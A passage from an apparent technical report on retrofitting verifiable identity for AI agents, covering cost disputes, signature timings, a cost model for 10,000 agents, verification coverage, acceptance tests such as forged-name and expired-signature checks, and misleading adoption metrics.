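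Regulators could discourage services from calling every act consequential by listing the consequential acts in the rule. Money-laundering laws already do this by setting the sums above which a bank must check a customer's identity. A service could still ask for identity for other acts, but it couldn't claim that the law required it to.

A shop can introduce an identity requirement gradually, as Google did. The shop first announces a date and records which agents would fail the requirement. From that date, it asks large hosted operators for a signature at checkout. To encourage participation, it offers identified agents benefits such as a higher spending limit or fewer interruptions. Agents that people run themselves can present an automatically issued ID or have their user confirm the order by phone.

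## Estimating the cost and testing the result

A retrofit is cheap if it only has to identify the operator of a hosted agent. Showing whom the agent acts for costs much more, and no credential can prove that the agent will behave well. People who disagree about the cost are often estimating it for retrofits that are meant to prove different things.

### The dispute over cost

A retrofit may be cheap because most of the parts already exist. An operator usually has a domain name and software that can make signatures, and many websites sit behind a network that can check them. Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth to work entirely in the headers of a web request, so neither the operator nor the website has to change its encryption software. They also wanted to keep the website's job familiar, so a site that now searches its logs for a name and an internet address would search for a verified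 web address instead. NIST expects existing ways of delegating access to cover many uses of agents inside companies.

GoDaddy, the largest seller of domain names, and Hashgraph Online (HOL), which develops standards for agents, have proposed two draft standards that they say operators can adopt "without changing how agents are deployed today" (*GoDaddy and HOL (Hashgraph Online) Propose Open Standards for Verifiable AI Agent Identity on DNS*, EIN Presswire). One draft gives agents in the Agent Name Service an identifier that works across registries, and the other lets outsiders audit the service's log. The claim is plausible because neither function requires changing the agent itself. But GoDaddy and HOL both gain if operators believe it, and neither draft covers what an agent may do or on whose behalf.

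Otsuka and colleagues argue the opposite. They identify five gaps in current identity systems, call them structural, and conclude that "more engineering effort alone will not close them":

- A valid credential can't show that an agent is still pursuing its user's goal.
- No production system proves who authorised an action after three or four handovers.
- Credentials stay valid when someone hijacks or copies the agent.
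- Companies set rules for agents they can't observe, and strict rules shut out small operators that lack the staff to comply.
- Nobody has measured what checking would cost across a large fleet of agents.

The two sides agree more than it seems. Otsuka and colleagues call authentication, which establishes who is calling, the most mature part of agent identity. GoDaddy and HOL don't claim that a domain name proves good conduct. One side is mostly estimating the cost of verifying the operator's name, while the other is asking for proof of authority and conduct.

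The word "structural" also fits the first gap better than the second. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) built a token that records every handover and lets each agent pass on only narrower permissions. Checking a token with five handovers took less than a millisecond. Getting thousands of services to accept one format is harder. That work is slow and expensive, but it doesn't need a scientific breakthrough. The token also doesn't keep a running total of spending, so Chloe's two agents could still exceed her $500 limit together.

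### What the computing costs

Signatures add very little data or processing time to a request. In Meunier and Major's sample request with an Ed25519 key, the three extra headers total about 450 bytes. According to the speed tables for lib25519 (2026), a library for this type of key, the widely used alternative OpenSSL needs about 111,000 processor cycles to sign a short message and 379,000 to check the signature on a 2022 AMD chip. At an assumed 3 billion cycles a second, that is 37 and 126 microseconds. These are cautious estimates, since lib25519 is about three times as fast at both.

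A billion signed requests would therefore take one processor core about 10 hours to sign and 35 hours to check, and would add 450 gigabytes of traffic. Assuming a core costs $0.05 an hour and traffic costs $0.05 a gigabyte, the total is about $25, nearly all of it for traffic.

Checks that provide stronger evidence take longer. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) and *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) report times for several kinds of check. These times come from different machines, so only the large differences in this table mean much.

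| What the check covers | Reported time |
|---|---|
| One signature (OpenSSL) | 0.13 ms, at the assumed processor speed |
| A certificate, the agent's list of skills and a log entry (*Governing Dynamic Capabilities*) | 0.62 ms |
| A permission passed on five times (Prakash) | 0.75 ms |
| Selected parts of a credential, with the rest hidden (*Governing Dynamic Capabilities*) | 15 ms to prepare, 14 ms to check |
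| A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about data without revealing the data (*Governing Dynamic Capabilities*) | 174 to 750 ms to prepare, 1.3 ms to check |
| Whether a prompt is safe, as judged by a language model (*Authenticated Workflows*) | 150 to 500 ms |
| An agent's identity on a blockchain (Xu and colleagues) | 6.5 seconds |

Waiting for the blockchain and the network took up most of the 6.5 seconds that Xu and colleagues measured. For comparison, when Prakash had one agent pass a job to another, the two language-model calls took 2.7 seconds and the identity checks took 2.4 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total.

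*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) reports timings for a system that also controls what the agent does. The signature and log checks took between a millionth and a thousandth as long as one model call. But tasks took about 18 times as long with the full system, which the paper attributes to model calls and aborted steps.

These figures also help with the fifth gap. Otsuka and colleagues warn that if every agent deals with every other, the number of checks could grow with the square of the number of agents. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs. If each pair met once a day and each side checked a signature, a year would cost about $64 at the assumed prices. If each side instead prepared a zero-knowledge proof that took 750 milliseconds on one core, the year would cost about $380,000. The warning is therefore reasonable for elaborate proofs but not for ordinary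 signatures.

### A cost model for 10,000 agents

Since computing is so cheap, nearly all the cost is people's time. It falls into four parts:

total = operators × (fixed cost + yearly running cost) + integrations × cost of changing each + services × cost of checking

An *integration* here is one connection between a service and either a single agent or a group of agents that share a key. Running costs include replacing keys and helping customers whose agents a service has wrongly refused.

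Suppose there are 10,000 agents. Three companies host 6,000 of them, 20 organisations run 3,000 for their own use, and 1,000 people each run one at home. Staff time costs $100 an hour, and home users value their own time at $30 an hour. Every number in the next table is either assumed or calculated from assumptions.

| | Hosted | Inside organisations | Self-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
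| Operators | 3 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Fixed cost per operator | $40,000 (400 hours) | $30,000 (300 hours) | $90 (3 hours) |
| Integrations to change | 6, at $4,000 each | 1,000, at $800 each | 1,000, at $30 each |
| Running cost per operator in the first year | $20,000 | $15,000 | $40, including $10 for a domain |
| Total for the first year | $204,000 | $1,700,000 | $160,000 |
| **Cost per agent** | **$34** | **$567** | **$160** |
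| Cost per agent with ten times as many agents | $3.40 | $297 | $160 |

The last row assumes that the same three companies and 20 organisations run all the extra agents. The hosting companies do no extra work, because their gateways sign for new agents just as they do for old ones, so their cost per agent falls by 90%. Organisations spread their fixed costs over more agents, but someone still has to change an integration for each new group. Each additional self-run agent has a new owner, who has to set it up from scratch.

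The services pay too. Suppose 100 services start checking. For 80 of them, a content delivery network does the checking, and each owner spends $400 choosing rules. The other 20 install their own checks at $8,000 each. Every service also spends $500 a year on support, which brings the total for all 100 to $242,000 in the first year.

The whole retrofit then costs about $2.3 million, or $231 per agent, but none of the three classes has an average cost close to that. Hosted agents are 60% of all agents but only 9% of the cost, while organisations' agents are 30% of all agents and 74% of the cost.

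The costs also cover different things. The $34 for a hosted agent pays only for a signature that names the operator. Suppose hosting companies also have to identify the customer behind each agent, every agent has a different customer, and enrolling and supporting each customer costs $10. The cost per agent rises to $44. With ten times as many agents, it falls to $13.40, but $10 of that stays fixed however large the company grows. The dispute over cheapness reflects this difference, because scale lowers the cost of naming operators much more than the cost of vouching for customers.

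Issuing IDs automatically changes the cost for self-run agents. If the software's developers and an issuing service together spend $120,000 in the first year, and each user needs $10 of support, the cost per agent is $130 with 1,000 users and $22 with 10,000. A service receiving one of these IDs still couldn't use it to identify the user.

The least certain assumption is that each integration inside an organisation takes eight hours. If old systems increase that to 40 hours, the cost per agent rises from $567 to $1,633. An organisation can replace this guess early by timing its first ten integrations, as long as they include a few difficult ones.

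### How much of the traffic services can verify

The useful measure of coverage is the share of requests that are both signed and checked. If agents' operators sign 60% of requests, and 40% of all requests go to services that check, then

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

and services can verify 24% of requests. If half of the verified requests also carry a code for the customer, services can link only 12% to a particular customer's account.

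The multiplication assumes that signing and checking are independent, which they probably aren't. Large hosted operators sign, and their agents may mostly visit large websites whose networks check. In that case the overlap is bigger, up to 40%. If the signed requests all went to services that don't check, services would verify none of them. The true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 40% given only the two percentages, so services have to measure it from their logs.

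The logs can mislead as well, because a service can't count unsigned agents that it takes for people. Suppose 60 of every 100 agent requests are signed, and the service recognises only half of the other 40. It will count 80 agent requests and report that 75% are signed.

If the two shares are independent, raising the smaller one first increases verified requests more than raising the larger one by the same amount. Raising the share that goes to checking services from 40% to 60% brings verified requests to 36%, while raising the signed share from 60% to 80% brings them to only 32%.

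**Weighting by value** can give a very different result from counting requests. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 agent requests, 870 only read a page and 130 buy, book or change something, in line with the 13% of visits that Cequence recorded in November. If each reading request puts $0.10 at stake and each of the others $100, the total is $13,087.

| Verified requests | Share of requests | Share of value |
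|---|---|---|
| 230 reading, 10 acting | 24% | 8% |
| 130 reading, 110 acting | 24% | 84% |

Both rows cover the same share of requests, but in the first, services can't verify most purchases. A retrofit that starts with checkouts and account changes can therefore protect most of the money while leaving most requests unsigned. The value assigned to reading needs some care, though, because a page that exposes a password file puts far more than ten cents at stake.

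### Five acceptance tests

An operator and a service should test the retrofit together before they withdraw any old credential. They should use a test agent and a test account, and repeat the tests for every route the agent can take, including any through the customer's own computer.

| Test | Result to expect | What a failure usually indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Send a request under the operator's name without its key | The service doesn't attribute the request to the operator | An old rule still trusts names, or the service looks up keys without their web address |
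| Send a request whose signature expired a minute ago | The service rejects the signature | The service ignores the expiry time, or its clock is wrong |
| Delete a key and keep signing with it | Every service stops accepting it once its stored copy expires | A service keeps keys too long or gets them from an outdated list |
| Change the agent's model but keep its key | A service that requires proof of the model refuses the agent | The proof covers the operator's key but not the configuration |
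| Pick one past action and trace it to its principal | The operator names the principal within the agreed time | A shared key, a gateway or a missing log entry breaks the trail |

The tester should send the **forged name** once with no signature, once with a signature from an unrelated key, and once with a signature from the sample key published in the standard. The service can treat the visitor as unknown and still serve it. It fails only if it gives the visitor the operator's privileges or records the visit as the operator's.

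In a similar set of tests, Prakash's system rejected all 600 attacks. There were six kinds, including expired tokens, wrong keys and altered tokens, each repeated 100 times. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but not agents that passed a permission on too many times or agents that gave no reason for passing it on. A program that applies a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so 100 repeats of one attack add little to the first few, and testers learn more from varying the attacks.

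The test with an **expired signature** should be paired with a second test that sends an exact copy of a genuine request before its signature expires. Many services will accept the copy, and Prakash's system doesn't stop such copies either. That may be acceptable for reading a page, but a shop that accepts a copied order needs another way to catch duplicates.

The withdrawn key should stop working within the storage time the operator set. The tester should record how long the slowest service takes to reject it. A second test takes the key directory offline without deleting anything. Services should then keep accepting the keys they have stored until those copies expire.

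A changed model will go unnoticed in most retrofits. If the operator promised only to prove its name, the tester should record the model as "not covered" instead of failing the retrofit. Where a service requires proof, the tester should also change the system prompt and one tool, each separately. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, comparing the hash of an agent's skills with the approved one took less than a microsecond, so speed is not a reason to omit the check. The service still has to trust whoever reports the hash. An unchanged agent should also pass after a restart, or the operator will soon face pressure to switch the check off.

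Tracing a past action tests the whole retrofit at once. The tester should choose the action from the service's log, because a search that starts from the operator's log can't find actions that the operator failed to record. The operator must then trace it using only what the service recorded, such as a time, a signature and an order number. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a company should be able to link every meaningful action to the agent, the person or system that started it, the permission in force at the time, and the environment in which the agent ran.

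Few companies could pass this test today. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey for Strata (2026), 28% of 285 IT and security professionals said their organisation could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system everywhere. These answers were self-reported, so a real test might give a lower figure. The time limit matters because 47% of respondents to another Alliance survey had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and detection and response took hours or days. A reasonable limit would be one hour for payments and one working day for everything else.

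The point where the trace stops shows what to fix:

- If it stops at a gateway, the two logs probably lack a common request number.
- If it stops at a shared account, the agents need separate credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 12% of organisations weren't even sure what kind of identity their agents' actions appear under.
- If it reaches the agent but not the principal, the operator didn't store the permission with the action.
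- If it finds only the principal's current permissions, someone has overwritten the old ones.

If a trace takes three days and misses its deadline, the cause is probably the time people spend finding logs and asking each other for access, rather than slow computers. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the service gives the agent's owner a signed 467-byte receipt for every action. Making a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds, and the owner can check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of processor time.

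One successful trace proves little, but an operator that traces 60 randomly chosen actions without a failure can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for traces is below 5%.

### Measures that mislead

The number of registered agents is the easiest figure to publish but among the least useful. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 transactions created 48% of all entries on Ethereum, because one transaction can register many agents. Counting only entries with a valid description file doesn't solve the problem. On BNB Smart Chain, 83% of entries had a valid file, but few of those declared a service.

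The number of forgeries a service blocks is also hard to interpret. It rises when attackers try harder, even if the checks haven't improved, and falls when attackers switch from forging agents' names to imitating ordinary browsers, which leaves the service no safer.

A test is more reliable than managers' confidence. In the Gravitee figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of those agents.
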